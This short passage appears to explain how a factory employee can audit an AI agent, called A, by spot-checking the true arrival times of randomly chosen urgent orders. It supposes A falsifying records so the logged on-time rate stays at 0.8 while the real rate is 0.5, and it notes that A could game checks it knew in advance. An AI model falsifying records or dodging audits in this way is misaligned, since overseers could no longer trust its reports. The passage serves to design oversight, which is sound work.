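A simpler option is for a factory employee to note the true arrival times of a few randomly chosen urgent orders. Suppose A's true on-time rate for urgent orders falls to 0.5, but A falsifies enough records to keep the logged rate at 0.8. Then 37.5% of the urgent orders logged as on time were really late, so checking five of them has about a 90% chance of finding at least one false record. A must not know in advance which orders the employee will check, or it could deliver those on time.
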